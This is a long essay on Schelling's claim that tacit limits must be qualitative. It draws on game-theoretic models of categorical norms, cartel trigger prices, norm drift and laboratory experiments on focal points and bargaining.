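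Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press doubt that reputations work this way. Mercer argues that people tend to attribute an adversary's retreat to the circumstances of the crisis rather than to a lasting lack of resolve. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Press studied German leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers during the Cold War. He found no evidence that they predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. He argues that leaders judge a threat by the power available to carry it out and the interests at stake.

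Schelling's defenders reply that his critics have mistaken remarks about the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union for a general theory. On their reading, he thought past conduct mattered in some bargaining situations and not in others. The historical evidence is also hard to interpret, because governments that expect a retreat to damage them badly will try not to retreat. The retreats that historians can study may therefore be the ones that revealed least about the governments that made them.

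Even if Press is right, his findings do not refute the fifth premise. He studied separate crises, often years apart and over different stakes, while Schelling's negotiator makes successive concessions in the same bargain. Power and interests hardly change between 49 per cent and 48. If the negotiator gave up one point because of them, he will probably give up the next for the same reason, so Press's account gives the premise some support within a single dispute.

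The same account suggests that the premise should fail where the stakes alone create a stopping place. If an army has fallen back to within a mile of its capital, its enemy can expect a battle even if there is no river, because the next mile matters far more than the previous one. Schelling says little about this possibility in these pages, perhaps because his examples use money and open country, where each unit is worth about as much as the one before.

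In an interview with the American Economic Association, the economist Robert Sugden suggested that the superpowers had tacitly agreed to give way in each other's spheres of influence. The United States did not intervene when Soviet forces invaded Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962. If he is right, these retreats gave neither government much reason to expect its rival to yield in the rival's own sphere.

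### One attempt or many

The argument also assumes, as Schelling mentions only in passing, that rivals may have only one attempt to settle on a limit. He says that "no gas" is almost the only possible agreement when failure "on the first try" may spoil the chances for any limit at all. His puzzles have this feature too, since the players write their answers once. If rivals have only one attempt, they need a limit that both can identify beforehand, because they cannot learn an unfamiliar figure from each other's conduct.

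Schelling had reason to think about a single attempt, because he was writing about nuclear war. He feared that the two sides might have only "a brief and busy instant" to decide whether a limited war was under way or an unlimited one had begun. Twelve hours of confusion about how to make contact could reduce the chance of restraint, whereas rivals in a long arms race have much more time.

In a hypothetical case, two navies patrol near each other's coasts. One always turns back 37 miles from shore, and after fifty patrols the other expects it. A stranger would be unlikely to guess 37, but the number stands out to the navies because of their shared experience. Both could then treat an approach to 30 miles as a departure from the usual practice, although neither has stated a rule.

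Myerson gives an example of how experience can sustain an expectation. The inhabitants of two islands meet in pairs each day and choose to be friendly or aggressive. Two friendly people get 50 each and two aggressive people get 20 each, while an aggressor who meets a friendly person gets 40 and leaves the other with nothing. On one island people expect friendliness, so anyone who turns aggressive gets 40 instead of 50. On the other they expect aggression, so anyone who tries being friendly gets nothing instead of 20. The payoffs are the same on both islands, so a visitor could not tell from them alone how the inhabitants behave.

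Prominence still matters when bargaining is repeated. Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* connects the growth of conventions with how people generalise from past cases. The same record can fit more than one rule. The first navy may turn back at 37 miles because it has adopted that distance, because it wants to stay just beyond radar range, or because its ships need the fuel to get home. All these rules predict the same behaviour until the second navy installs better radar. The two sides then need to have learned the same rule, and "the same distance as before" has the advantage of simplicity.

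Learning also requires both sides to survive their early mistakes. The navies can misjudge each other several times with little harm, but two governments exchanging nuclear strikes may not get a second attempt, so the argument is much stronger in the nuclear case.

### Focal points found afterwards

Sugden's suggestion about Hungary and Cuba is open to the complaint that observers identify focal points only after the event. Spheres of influence seem an obvious line once both superpowers have given way. If the Soviet Union had stood firm over Cuba, an observer might just as easily have said that the focal principle was defending allies. Schelling's competition to write identical limits would help answer the complaint, but it leaves open why a rational person should choose an outcome merely because it stands out.

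The philosopher D. H. Hodgson devised a game, now called Hi-Lo, that illustrates the difficulty. Two players each choose high or low without communicating. Both get $10 if both choose high, $1 if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. Almost anyone would choose high. But high is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is likely enough to choose it, and a player who is sure the other will choose low should choose low too. The theory of individual choice seems unable to explain why each player should expect the other to choose high.

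Schelling and Hodgson thought that people succeed in such games by departing from the usual principles of individually rational choice. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* recounts Gauthier's 1975 argument that they need not depart from them. Gauthier argued that noticing a conspicuous option changes the choice each player faces. Suppose a couple could meet at any of ten places, one of which stands out to both of them. Each can go to that place or pick one of the ten at random. If both go to the conspicuous place, they meet for certain. If either picks at random, they meet one time in ten. Going to the conspicuous place is therefore never worse than picking at random, and is much better if the other person goes there too.

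This gives an individual a reason to use a focal point, provided both people notice the same one, but it does not help an observer predict which one they will notice. Sugden also argues that Gauthier's later theory of cooperation, in which rational people accept constraints on pursuing their own interests, has more in common with Schelling and Hodgson than his early disagreement with them suggests.

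Michael Bacharach, an economist, came closer to answering the complaint about prediction. In his variable frame theory, people can choose an option only under a description that occurs to them. Suppose two people must name the same whole percentage between 1 and 99. If "a multiple of ten" is the only description that occurs to them, they have nine figures to choose from and will match one time in nine. If "half" occurs to both, they can both choose 50 and match every time. An investigator could try to predict what one group will choose by first asking another group what they notice about the options. The theory also implies a risk for enemies, since generals trained in different countries may not describe a map or a weapon in the same way.

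Bacharach later argued that players in games like Hi-Lo ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" A pair who ask the first question will choose high without having to work out each other's expectations. Governments at war share an interest in keeping it limited, but they may be much less inclined to think of themselves as a pair.

### The version that the argument supports

Together, the premises support the looser reading of the claim, in which "in kind" means that a limit stands out to both sides. They do not show that tacit limits must follow a boundary between recognised categories. The river and the 50 per cent share serve the same role in Schelling's reasoning, although only the river is a physical break, and his reasoning allows a precedent, a formula or an announced figure to serve it too.

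The strength of Schelling's argument depends on the circumstances. Enemies who have one chance to settle on a limit and can barely communicate almost need one that stands out. Rivals who deal with each other for years can announce a figure, hold to it under pressure and come to expect it of each other. They may also stop where the stakes rise sharply. For these rivals, Schelling gives good reason to think that a limit in kind will often be easier to find, but not that a limit of degree is impossible.

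## Why joint enforcement is hard at a point on a scale

Schelling was mainly concerned with how rivals find a limit. Even when they already have one, because somebody announced a figure or years of practice made it familiar, they may fail to enforce it if punishment takes more than one party and each has to rely on its own estimate of what happened. *Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) models this problem to explain why many social rules depend on a category even where people care about a quantity. Governments have a rule against chemical weapons, for example, but no comparable rule against killing more than a certain number of civilians.

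The model seems not to have been published in a journal. *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, a 2022 preprint by Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues, revised the proofs and added experiments. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as a preprint.

### Two observers and one violation

In the 2018 draft's main example, France and the United States each estimate how many civilians the Syrian government has killed, then decide, without consulting each other, whether to impose sanctions. They are supposed to follow a threshold rule, which means punishing whenever an observed quantity exceeds a stated value, here 1 per cent of the population. Each country's estimate is a private signal, meaning that it is imperfect and the other country does not see it.

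Neither country wants to punish alone. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate this with the following payoffs to one observer:

| | The other punishes | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| She punishes | 4 | 0 |
| She abstains | 2 | 4 |

Her best choice depends on how likely she thinks the other is to punish. If she puts the chance at one half, punishing is worth 2 on average (half of 4 plus half of 0) and abstaining is worth 3 (half of 2 plus half of 4), so she abstains. If she is certain the other will punish, she does better to punish too. The two choices are equally good when she puts the chance at two-thirds. Hoffman and colleagues call this figure, the confidence she needs before she will punish, p. If the four payoffs, read from left to right and top to bottom, are a, b, c and d, then p = (d − b) / (a − c + d − b), which here is 4/6, or 0.67.

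A high p means punishing alone is a worse mistake than failing to join in. If failing to join in is worse, p is below one half.

### Why the threshold moves

Suppose the rule is to punish any government that kills more than 1,000 civilians, and each observer's estimate can be wrong by up to 100 in either direction. Before making their estimates, the observers regard every death toll within a wide range as equally likely.

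Suppose an observer's estimate is exactly 1,000, which is the threshold. The true number could be anything from 900 to 1,100, and she has no reason to think it is above 1,000 rather than below. The other observer's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so it is as likely to be above hers as below it. She must therefore put the chance that the other will punish at 50 per cent. She needs 67 per cent, so she abstains.

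An observer whose estimate is 1,001 is hardly more confident, although the rule tells her to punish. She won't be confident enough until her estimate reaches about 1,037. The other observer can work this out, and will also wait for an estimate of 1,037. But once both are waiting for 1,037, an observer with exactly that estimate again gives the other a 50 per cent chance of punishing. She therefore waits for about 1,073, then for 1,110, and so on until neither observer would punish anything. With a p below one half, the threshold slides down instead, and they end up punishing everything. It stays where it is only if p is exactly one half. (The 2018 draft prints a smaller step, which would be about 31 deaths here instead of 37. That figure does not follow from the draft's own formula for an observer's beliefs, but the threshold slides in the same direction either way.)

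The observers can't solve the problem by agreeing to consider only whether their estimates are over 1,000, because each still knows when her own estimate was close to that number.

This proof works however small the errors are, but when they are small the threshold rises very slowly. If estimates were never wrong by more than one death, each step would be about a third of a death, and the observers would need more than 1,300 rounds of reasoning to move the threshold from 1,000 to 1,500. Few officials would think that far ahead, so Hoffman and colleagues also simulated a population that learns by experience. Strategies that earned more in one round became more common in the next, and a few players switched to a threshold at random. When p was above one half, the average threshold rose until nobody punished. Apart from special cases, the result also holds for larger groups of observers and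 for punishments that vary in size.

### Why a yes-or-no question is different

Suppose the rule is to punish any government that uses chemical weapons, and each observer tests for residue. In the draft's example, one alleged attack in five is real and each test has a 5 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer. Out of 10,000 alleged attacks, 2,000 are real. The first observer detects 1,900, and both observers detect 1,805. Of the 8,000 false allegations, the first observer wrongly confirms 400, and both wrongly confirm 20. So the first observer gets 2,300 positive results, and the other observer also gets a positive result in 1,825 of those cases, or 79 per cent. That is above the 67 per cent she needs, so she punishes. After a negative result, the chance that the other will punish is only 6 per cent, so she abstains. The rule holds for any p between 0.06 and 0.79.

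The result of this example depends on its numbers, though. If the tests were wrong 10 per cent of the time, a positive result would make the observer only 65 per cent confident, which is slightly too low. If the tests were wrong 5 per cent of the time but only one alleged attack in twenty was real, her confidence would be 50 per cent, the same as at a threshold. Observers therefore need both a clear category and tests that are reliable enough for how rare violations are.

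A yes-or-no answer may also depend on a measurement along a scale. A laboratory that tests soil for residue measures its concentration, and an observer whose sample barely exceeds the detection limit has good reason to doubt that another laboratory would find any. The rule works best when most samples are either clean or heavily contaminated.

Yoeli and colleagues give a general condition that helps explain the difficulty. A threshold rule can hold only if an observer's confidence that the other will punish passes from below p to above p exactly at the threshold. With a yes-or-no question, that confidence jumps from 6 to 79 per cent, but on a smooth scale it rises gradually and is at 50 per cent when her estimate is at the threshold.

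Confidence could also jump on a numerical scale if nothing ever happened near the limit. Suppose governments kill either fewer than 100 civilians or more than 5,000, and estimates are wrong by no more than 100. A limit of 2,000 would work, because no observer's estimate would be close to it. In this model, a limit is easy to enforce when the gap between the events on either side of it is wide compared with the errors in the estimates.

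Violations occur at random in the model, but a real government can choose how far to go. Once it knows the limit is 2,000, it may stop at 2,050, inside the gap. The strait between Taiwan and the mainland is a more dependable gap, because an army cannot halt halfway across.

### Scales with few steps

Threshold rules also do better on a coarse scale. Suppose observers rate violations from 1 to 10, each rating can be wrong by one step, and the rule is to punish at 5 or above. An observer who reads 5 knows that the other may read anything from 3 to 7, with a two-thirds chance of reading at least 5. If she reads 4, that chance is one-third. The rule therefore holds if p is between one-third and two-thirds.

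If ratings can be wrong by up to k steps in either direction, the rule holds when p is within 1/(2(2k + 1)) of one half. That range is 0.4 to 0.6 when k is 2 and about 0.48 to 0.52 when k is 10. Yoeli and colleagues' printed theorem gives a range twice as wide, apparently because they dropped a factor of 2. The narrower range agrees with the worked figures in the 2018 draft.

The difficulty of joint enforcement depends on the size of the errors compared with the size of a step. Two governments that count a third country's aircraft carriers will probably get the same number, and if neither ever miscounts, they can enforce a limit of five whatever their p. They would find it much harder to enforce a limit of 500,000 soldiers. Both limits are limits of degree, but a limit of degree can be as easy to enforce as a limit in kind when the units are large and hard to hide.

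### Exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues describe several situations in which a threshold rule can hold on a smooth scale. The most important is when the observers share a public signal, a measurement that they all see and know the others see. In their example, Harvard students could have a custom of wearing flip-flops only when the large digital thermometer over Harvard Square shows at least 95 degrees. A student who sees 95 knows that everyone else sees 95, even if the thermometer is wrong. Similarly, France and the United States could enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they committed to reviewing all their estimates together at the United Nations. They could also commit in advance to a particular action.

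A threshold can also hold when one party enforces it alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency sues companies whose pollution exceeds a stated level, and it doesn't need to guess whether another agency will sue too. People choosing a partner can likewise use any cut-off they like.

If punishment becomes more worthwhile as the harm grows, the confidence p that observers need falls. A threshold can then hold at the one level of harm where p is exactly one half. This is a little like the army near its capital, which fights because the next mile matters so much. But the parties can't choose this level, and it may be far from the limit they would want.

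The same problem arises if middling harms are more common than extreme ones. An observer with an unusually low estimate will suspect that it is partly an error and expect the other's estimate to be higher. So there is one low estimate at which she thinks the other is exactly two-thirds likely to punish. Suppose harms follow a bell curve and the errors are half as spread out as the harms. With a p of two-thirds, the only threshold that could hold would have the observers punish in about nine cases out of ten. Even this threshold is unstable. When Hoffman and colleagues started a simulation at such a point, it drifted until nobody punished.

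People may also prefer categories simply because they are easier to notice, remember and describe. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this matters but doubt that it explains everything, since categorical rules survive where the stakes are high and officials think carefully. Their example is Iwo Jima, where Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that gas would be more effective or humane than conventional weapons. This is a weak objection to Schelling, because his rivals also think carefully, yet neither can work out by thought alone which figure the other has in mind. However, the model makes the distinctive prediction that people should care more about categories when they have to punish together than when each can act alone.

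### A cartel with a public price

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, models a cartel that enforces a limit of degree. Each firm agrees to hold down its output, but no firm can see how much the others produce. They can all see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak. If the price drops below a trigger price, every firm raises its output to the level it would choose without a cartel. After a fixed period, they all return to the agreed limits.

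A made-up example shows how this can deter cheating. Each firm earns 10 a month on average while all hold back, and 4 a month during a price war. A firm that secretly overproduces gains an extra 4 that month. The price falls below the trigger one month in ten if everyone complies and four months in ten if one firm cheats. If a price war lasts three months, it costs each firm nearly 14 compared with what it would otherwise expect to earn. Cheating makes a war 30 percentage points more likely, so on average it costs the firm slightly more than the 4 it gains. A two-month war would be too short to deter cheating.

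In this model no firm actually cheats, so every price war follows a chance fall in demand. The firms know this and fight anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they excused low prices. Maintaining restraint therefore reduces their earnings, and in the example each firm earns about 8.6 a month over time instead of 10.

A trigger price of $50 can work even if nothing distinguishes it from $49 or $51. When the price is $49.90, each firm knows that all the others have seen the same price and are about to raise their output, so it doesn't have to compare a private estimate with one it can't see. Hoffman and colleagues argue that a threshold is harder to enforce when it depends on private information. In their example, colluding firms would find it easier to sell only through De Beers, the diamond company, than to keep every price at least 20 per cent above costs that only the seller knows.

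Green and Porter provide a good counterexample to the idea that a point on a scale can never hold. But they assume that the firms already know the trigger, so they do not explain how firms would settle on $50 without talking, and Schelling's problem of how to find the limit remains.

### Two rivals watching each other

In Hoffman and colleagues' model, two observers judge a third party, whereas rivals in an arms race judge each other. A government that catches its rival cheating can often retaliate alone. To that extent, the rivals are closer to the environmental agency than to France and the United States.

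Suppose two governments each promise to keep no more than 100 missiles, and each one's estimate of the other's arsenal can be wrong by up to 10. A government that estimates 115 knows that its rival has broken the limit. It can retaliate by building more missiles, whether or not anybody else has reached the same estimate. The rival knows its own total exactly, so it can avoid the risk of retaliation by stopping at 90. This makes the effective limit somewhat lower than the stated one, but it does not fall any further.

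Noise also makes a limit hard to enforce. Downs and Rocke's work on tacit bargaining deals with arms races, which seldom have anything like a market price that every government can see. Each government has to rely on a private estimate of its rival's arsenal, which may be wrong because of imperfect intelligence or misinterpretation, two of the sources of doubt that Downs, Rocke and Siverson listed. Suppose the limit is 100 missiles and estimates can be off by up to 10 in either direction, with every error equally likely. A government that retaliates whenever its estimate is above 100 will punish a rival with exactly 100 missiles about half the time. If it waits for an estimate above 110, it will never punish a rival that complies, but it will have only one chance in ten of catching a rival with 102.

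A mistaken punishment is also more dangerous here than in the cartel, where the firms all know when a price war has started, why it started and when it will end. A government that has kept to 100 missiles may see its rival begin to build more and not know that an intelligence error is the cause. It will probably regard the build-up as unprovoked and build more missiles itself. The rival may then take that response as proof that its original estimate was right.

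Coordination also matters when each side will show restraint only if it expects the other to, as in Myerson's example of the two islands. With his payoffs, being friendly is the better choice only if the other person is at least two-thirds likely to be friendly, the same p as in Hoffman and colleagues' example. Suppose two governments with these payoffs intend to stay restrained after a minor border incident and to abandon restraint after a serious one, and each privately assesses how serious the incident was. A government whose assessment falls exactly on the line will think the other is only 50% likely to stay restrained, so it will abandon restraint. By the same steps as before, the two governments will abandon restraint after smaller and smaller incidents.

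We can thus learn more from the model about whether rivals will keep trusting an arrangement after an ambiguous event than about whether one of them will punish a clear violation. It fits best where several parties must punish together, as allies do when they impose sanctions, or as governments might to enforce a limit on AI training compute.

### Drift when small departures are cheap

A point on a scale can also fail to hold when everybody observes it accurately, if people lose little by departing from it slightly. *"Doing what others do" does not stabilize continuous norms* (Yan, Mathew and Boyd, 2023) examines how norms change in populations whose members gain by behaving like each other. In earlier models, people had a few separate options, and different groups could settle permanently on different ones. When behaviour and social rewards both varied continuously, groups no longer stayed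 where they started. Even weak outside influences, such as individual preferences or features of the environment, determined where they ended up.

For example, a village might expect everyone to give 30 per cent of the harvest to a common store. Someone who gives less saves one unit for each percentage point held back, but loses social standing equal to the square of the shortfall. Holding back half a point saves 0.5 and loses only 0.25, so everybody gives 29.5 per cent. If that becomes the new norm, everybody gains by holding back another half-point, and the village ends up giving nothing. If villagers could give only 30 per cent or nothing, a defector would save 30 and lose 900, so the norm would hold.

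Schelling worried about retreats that reveal weakness, while Volokh worried about changes too small to be worth resisting. Yan and colleagues' result is closer to Volokh's concern, because nobody in the village learns anything about anyone's resolve. In *Weak content preferences stabilize culture*, Acerbi and de Courson reach the compatible result that weak but steady preferences determine where a culture settles when combined with social influence that favours no direction.

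A 2024 model suggests that groups can maintain limits of degree by reinforcing them. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, agree that imitation alone does little to preserve a tradition. In their model, people combine an estimate of their group's average behaviour with a bias that everyone shares. If the group average is 60, the bias favours 50, and people give the average nine times as much weight as the bias, the next average will be 59, the one after that 58.1, and the tradition will gradually disappear. But if people reward those who follow the group's norm or punish those who don't, so that followers do better, the group can maintain an arbitrary position on the scale.

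Yan and colleagues had concluded that social sanctions might not be enough to keep up contributions to a common good, so the two papers differ on an important point. It could matter whether people punish departures from current behaviour or from a remembered standard. If the villagers always measured the shortfall from 30 per cent, each would still hold back half a point, but nobody would gain by going further. Manning and colleagues find that past traditions can influence a group after its behaviour has changed. If this reasoning applies to rivals, a fixed and public figure should resist erosion better than a rule of roughly matching the other side.

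Manning and colleagues assume people are drawn to a group's average, but Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, found that a model in which people prefer clusters of common choices often fits data on human decisions better. If half a group is at each end of a scale, the average is in the middle, where there may be nobody to imitate. A figure that many people already use might therefore attract others even if it is not the average.

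Real norms are not always all-or-nothing. Jindani and Young (2023), in *The dynamics of costly social norms*, point out that costly customs such as duelling, footbinding and conspicuous consumption usually have many intermediate versions. Norms also do not always depend on punishment. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A norm about harvest division*, found that the Derung people of southern China keep to a rule for dividing the harvest mainly because they want to follow tradition, even though they dislike the rule and do not expect anyone to punish them for breaking it. Two rival governments are less likely to share such a tradition, although Schelling thought they had acquired one about nuclear weapons.

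### Rules that allow no excuses

Lie-Panis and colleagues offer another reason for strict rules. Observers often can't tell whether someone who fails to cooperate has a good excuse. In their model, each person first decides whether to contribute to a common good. Contributing is usually easy, but sometimes a person faces real hardship and contributing would burden them more than it would benefit the group. Someone who just doesn't want to contribute can pretend to face hardship and sometimes be believed. Other people then decide whom to trust in later dealings.

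A group can excuse anyone who appears to face hardship (a flexible norm) or excuse nobody (a rigid norm). In the illustrations by Lie-Panis and colleagues, an ordinary contribution lowers a person's payoff by 0.5, and the next partner's trust raises it by 2. Under the rigid norm, people contribute in normal times if they value a payoff in the next round at least 25 per cent as much as one now. Under the flexible norm, if false excuses work 40 per cent of the time, this threshold rises to about 42 per cent. People who value the next payoff at a rate between the two thresholds contribute under the rigid norm but make false excuses under the flexible one.

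Rigidity is inefficient because some people contribute even when they face real hardship. In the same example, each of these contributions takes 2 from the contributor and gives the others only 0.75. Lie-Panis and colleagues conclude that flexible norms are more efficient but rigid ones are more robust. When people are patient and false excuses seldom work, only the flexible norm is sustainable. As people become less patient and excuses become easier to fake, only the rigid norm is sustainable, and if people are impatient enough, neither is.

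The model suggests that rivals should avoid rules with exceptions, because they have little trust in each other and many opportunities to make excuses. "Gas only in defence" lets each side argue that it was defending itself, while "no gas" allows no excuses. But a rule without exceptions can set a point on a scale rather than a limit in kind. Lie-Panis and colleagues give speed limits as an example of rigid rules, which apply even on an empty road in perfect conditions. A cap of 100 missiles would be as rigid as a ban on gas if neither government accepted any reason for exceeding it.

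## Laboratory evidence on labels, numbers and thresholds

Since the early 1990s, economists have paid people to make matching choices without talking, and have varied which choice stands out. These experiments mostly test the looser reading of Schelling's claim, that a tacit limit only has to stand out to both sides. A few surveys come closer to testing the stricter reading by comparing how people react to categories and to amounts.

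### Schelling's questionnaires

Schelling gave his puzzles to what he called an "unscientific sample", usually of a few dozen people. When they only had to match each other, most of them did. Of 42 people who called heads or tails, 36 said heads. In a puzzle about meeting a stranger in New York City, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling thought the station might have been popular partly because his respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut.

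The subjects found it harder to coordinate on numbers. When they could write any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1. When they had to name the same sum of money, 38 out of 41 named a power of ten, but only 12 named $1,000,000. Choosing a round number ruled out most sums but still left several possibilities. Similarly, when they chose from a list of six numbers, 7 got only slightly more votes than 100.

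Schelling also tried puzzles in which the players preferred different outcomes. In a heads-or-tails game that paid A more for matching on heads and B more for matching on tails, 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads. If these A's and B's had been paired at random, about 58 per cent of the pairs would have matched. The A's would have averaged $1.66 and the B's $1.25. The focal point therefore made A better off than if both players had tossed coins, and left B about the same.

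The map with two commanders gave a much clearer result. Fourteen people on each side drew their line along the river. The other 15 people drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of opposing commanders among them would have avoided a clash. This is good evidence for the claim in the situation Schelling had in mind, where rivals have one attempt and no way to talk. But the map had no conspicuous number as an alternative to the river, so the result doesn't show whether the line had to be a physical feature.

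Another of his puzzles counts against the strict version. One person has lost $16 and another has found it. The owner offers a $2 reward and the finder wants half. Each must write down a claim without further discussion, and both get nothing if the claims total more than $16. Before they write, a respected mediator tells each separately that a two-to-one split seems reasonable, perhaps rounded to $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and that he is suggesting the same to the other. All eight owners and all seven finders went along with the $5 reward.

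A third of $16 is $5.33, so even the mediator's formula didn't give exactly $5, and he had no power to enforce that figure. It became the obvious answer because he had named it and both players knew that the other had heard it. Fifteen people answering a questionnaire can't establish much, but the result is what one would expect if a single announcement can make a point on a scale stand out.

### Labels when interests conflict

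*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) studied games in which players care only about matching, and many later experimenters have replicated and extended this work. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) concludes from it that people find focal points easily when they have no reason to prefer one match over another.

Labels helped players coordinate much less in one experiment when the players had reason to prefer different options. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had players choose between options labelled X and Y. When every match paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two random players would match 64 per cent of the time. The researchers then raised the payoff for matching to $5.10 for one player on one option and for the other player on the other option. The share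 choosing X dropped to 52 per cent and the expected rate of matching to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent that players would achieve by tossing coins.

With only ten cents at stake, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than the players it put at a disadvantage, so their choices tended not to match. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most players chose the option that paid them more, and the expected rate of matching was 46 or 47 per cent. Contrary to Schelling's expectation, many of the less favoured players and some of the favoured ones did not choose X.

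Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether people coordinate better when more money is at stake. They repeated the games with all payoffs divided by ten and with all payoffs tripled. Larger stakes led more people to choose the conspicuous label when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal.

Crawford and colleagues' players chose between ready-made divisions of money, which is not much like bargaining. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) designed a game in which players claim objects instead. Each player has a base on a grid of 81 squares, which also holds discs worth money. The players claim discs without seeing each other's claims, and if they claim the same disc, neither gets anything. In some versions with two discs, one disc is nearer to each player's base, which hints at who should claim which. In others,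 the positions give no such hint.

| Values of the two discs | Left and right players who claimed the nearer disc | Earnings with the hint, as a share of the maximum | Earnings without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 76% and 78% | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 66% and 62% | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 66% and 52% | 36.9% | 35.0% |

When the two discs were equally valuable, the hint raised earnings from 46.7 to 84.4 per cent of the maximum. It still helped when the discs were worth 6 and 5, or 8 and 3, but made no significant difference when they were worth 10 and 1.

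These results support the looser reading of Schelling's claim, as long as the conflict is mild. They don't support the stricter reading, because distance is a matter of degree, and discs two and six squares away don't belong to different categories. Players could use distance because the question of which disc is nearer to each player has a definite answer that both can see.

Unequal payoffs may hinder coordination because people dislike ending up with less than someone else, or because they disagree over which match to make. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separated the two explanations. In the game's cover story, a husband and wife have to meet at one of two pizza restaurants. She likes pizza more than he does, so she will enjoy the evening more wherever they meet, but neither prefers one restaurant to the other. People coordinated better in this game than when each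 player preferred a different outcome, even when the favoured player got 17 and the other got 4. Conflict over which outcome to choose therefore seems to hinder coordination more than inequality does. This suggests that governments may find it easier to settle on a limit that favours one side when the alternatives favour that side too.

Governments seldom know exactly how much a rival values each possible outcome. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) found that this kind of ignorance did not help players coordinate. Players who knew only their own payoffs let these guide their choices, even though that could not help them coordinate, instead of relying only on the conspicuous features of the situation. Those features had little effect on their success.

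Some evidence is more favourable to Schelling. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025), Isoni and Sugden again found that players were more likely to claim near discs than far ones, although favoured players sometimes declined the advantage. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng (2019) had pairs of people play as a single player. The pairs chose the conspicuous option more often than individuals did, especially when payoffs differed only slightly. This is encouraging because committees make many of the decisions Schelling wrote about.

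But players from different countries may respond to different hints. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing (2014) studied a game with one equal outcome and two unequal ones. Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow a hint toward an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more strongly to a hint toward the equal one. Bacharach's theory would predict such a mismatch.

### Talking, and a single message

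Schelling expected focal points to influence open bargaining too, though less strongly. In 2014, Isoni and colleagues tested this with their disc game by giving players 90 seconds to make claims that both could see and revise. They concluded that players mainly tried to leave no money unclaimed, and after that to keep the shares as equal as possible. The positions of the discs affected who got the larger share only when several divisions did equally well on both counts. Once people can negotiate, an incidental feature such as position seems to matter much less than the sums of money.

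A single message from one side can have a very large effect. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1993) used a game with two ways to match. One gave the first player 600 points and the second player 200, and the other reversed the payoffs. Players reached the first player's preferred outcome in 19 per cent of cases without communication, and in 96 per cent when the first player could send a non-binding message about what they intended to do.

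This result agrees with the answers to Schelling's puzzle about the letter R. Five of the eight people in the proposer's position chose R, as did eight of the nine who had heard the proposal. But Cooper and colleagues' players had only two options and could not send competing messages, whereas one government may announce a limit of 37 aircraft and its rival a limit of 25.

Even without a message from the first player, the pair reached that player's preferred outcome in 62 per cent of cases when both knew who chose first but the second player could not see the choice. Knowing the order apparently made it seem natural for the second player to defer.

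### Equal shares

People settle on half more often than any other number. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. In most experiments, offers average between 40 and 50 per cent, and half is often the most common offer, although a proposer who expected the other to accept any gain would offer the smallest possible amount. Responders often reject offers below 20 per cent.

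As with Schelling's $100 problem, it is hard to say how much of this is coordination. Responders may reject low offers because they resent them, and proposers may offer half because they think it is fair or fear rejection. Isoni and colleagues therefore prefer to test focal points with labels, since few people would choose an option just because they liked the letter X. But a limit on weapons also distributes gains and losses, and if fairness makes an equal limit easier to maintain, governments can benefit from that even if it isn't coordination.

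A more serious difficulty is that people have to agree on what to divide equally. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf (1979) had pairs bargain over 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its owner a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize. The two players could have different prizes, such as $20 for one and $5 for the other. With 50 tickets each, these players could expect to win $10 and $2.50. If the first took 20 tickets and the second 80, both could expect $4. Players who knew only their own prize often divided the tickets equally, but those who knew both prizes often equalised the expected winnings.

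Judith Mehta and colleagues (1992) found something similar with playing cards. Two players each received four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces were worth £10 together, and any other combination was worth nothing. If both players held aces, they had to pool them, and each wrote down how much of the £10 they wanted. Among players with two aces, 95 per cent asked for £5. Among those with three, 52 per cent asked for £5, 24 per cent for £6 and only 12 per cent for £7.50, the amount proportional to their aces. Among those with one, 48 per cent asked for £5 and 33 per cent for £2.50.

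When both principles led to £5, nearly everybody asked for £5. When the principles conflicted, some players invented their own compromise, and a player who asked for £6 got nothing if the other asked for £5. Conspicuous numbers can therefore interfere with each other, as they seemed to in the tax puzzle. The strict claim fails here because people do coordinate on a number, but they do so reliably only when there is no good case for another number.

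### A danger point on the scale

In all these games, a number matters only because the players expect each other to use it. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's climate games, published in 2012 and 2014, added a threshold that directly affected the players' losses. Players could pay to reduce emissions, and everyone in a group lost money if the group's total reductions fell short of the threshold. They could first exchange non-binding proposals and pledges. When players knew the threshold exactly, most groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay somewhere within a wide range, cooperation collapsed. In the later games, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range, and groups often reached the threshold once the range was narrow enough.

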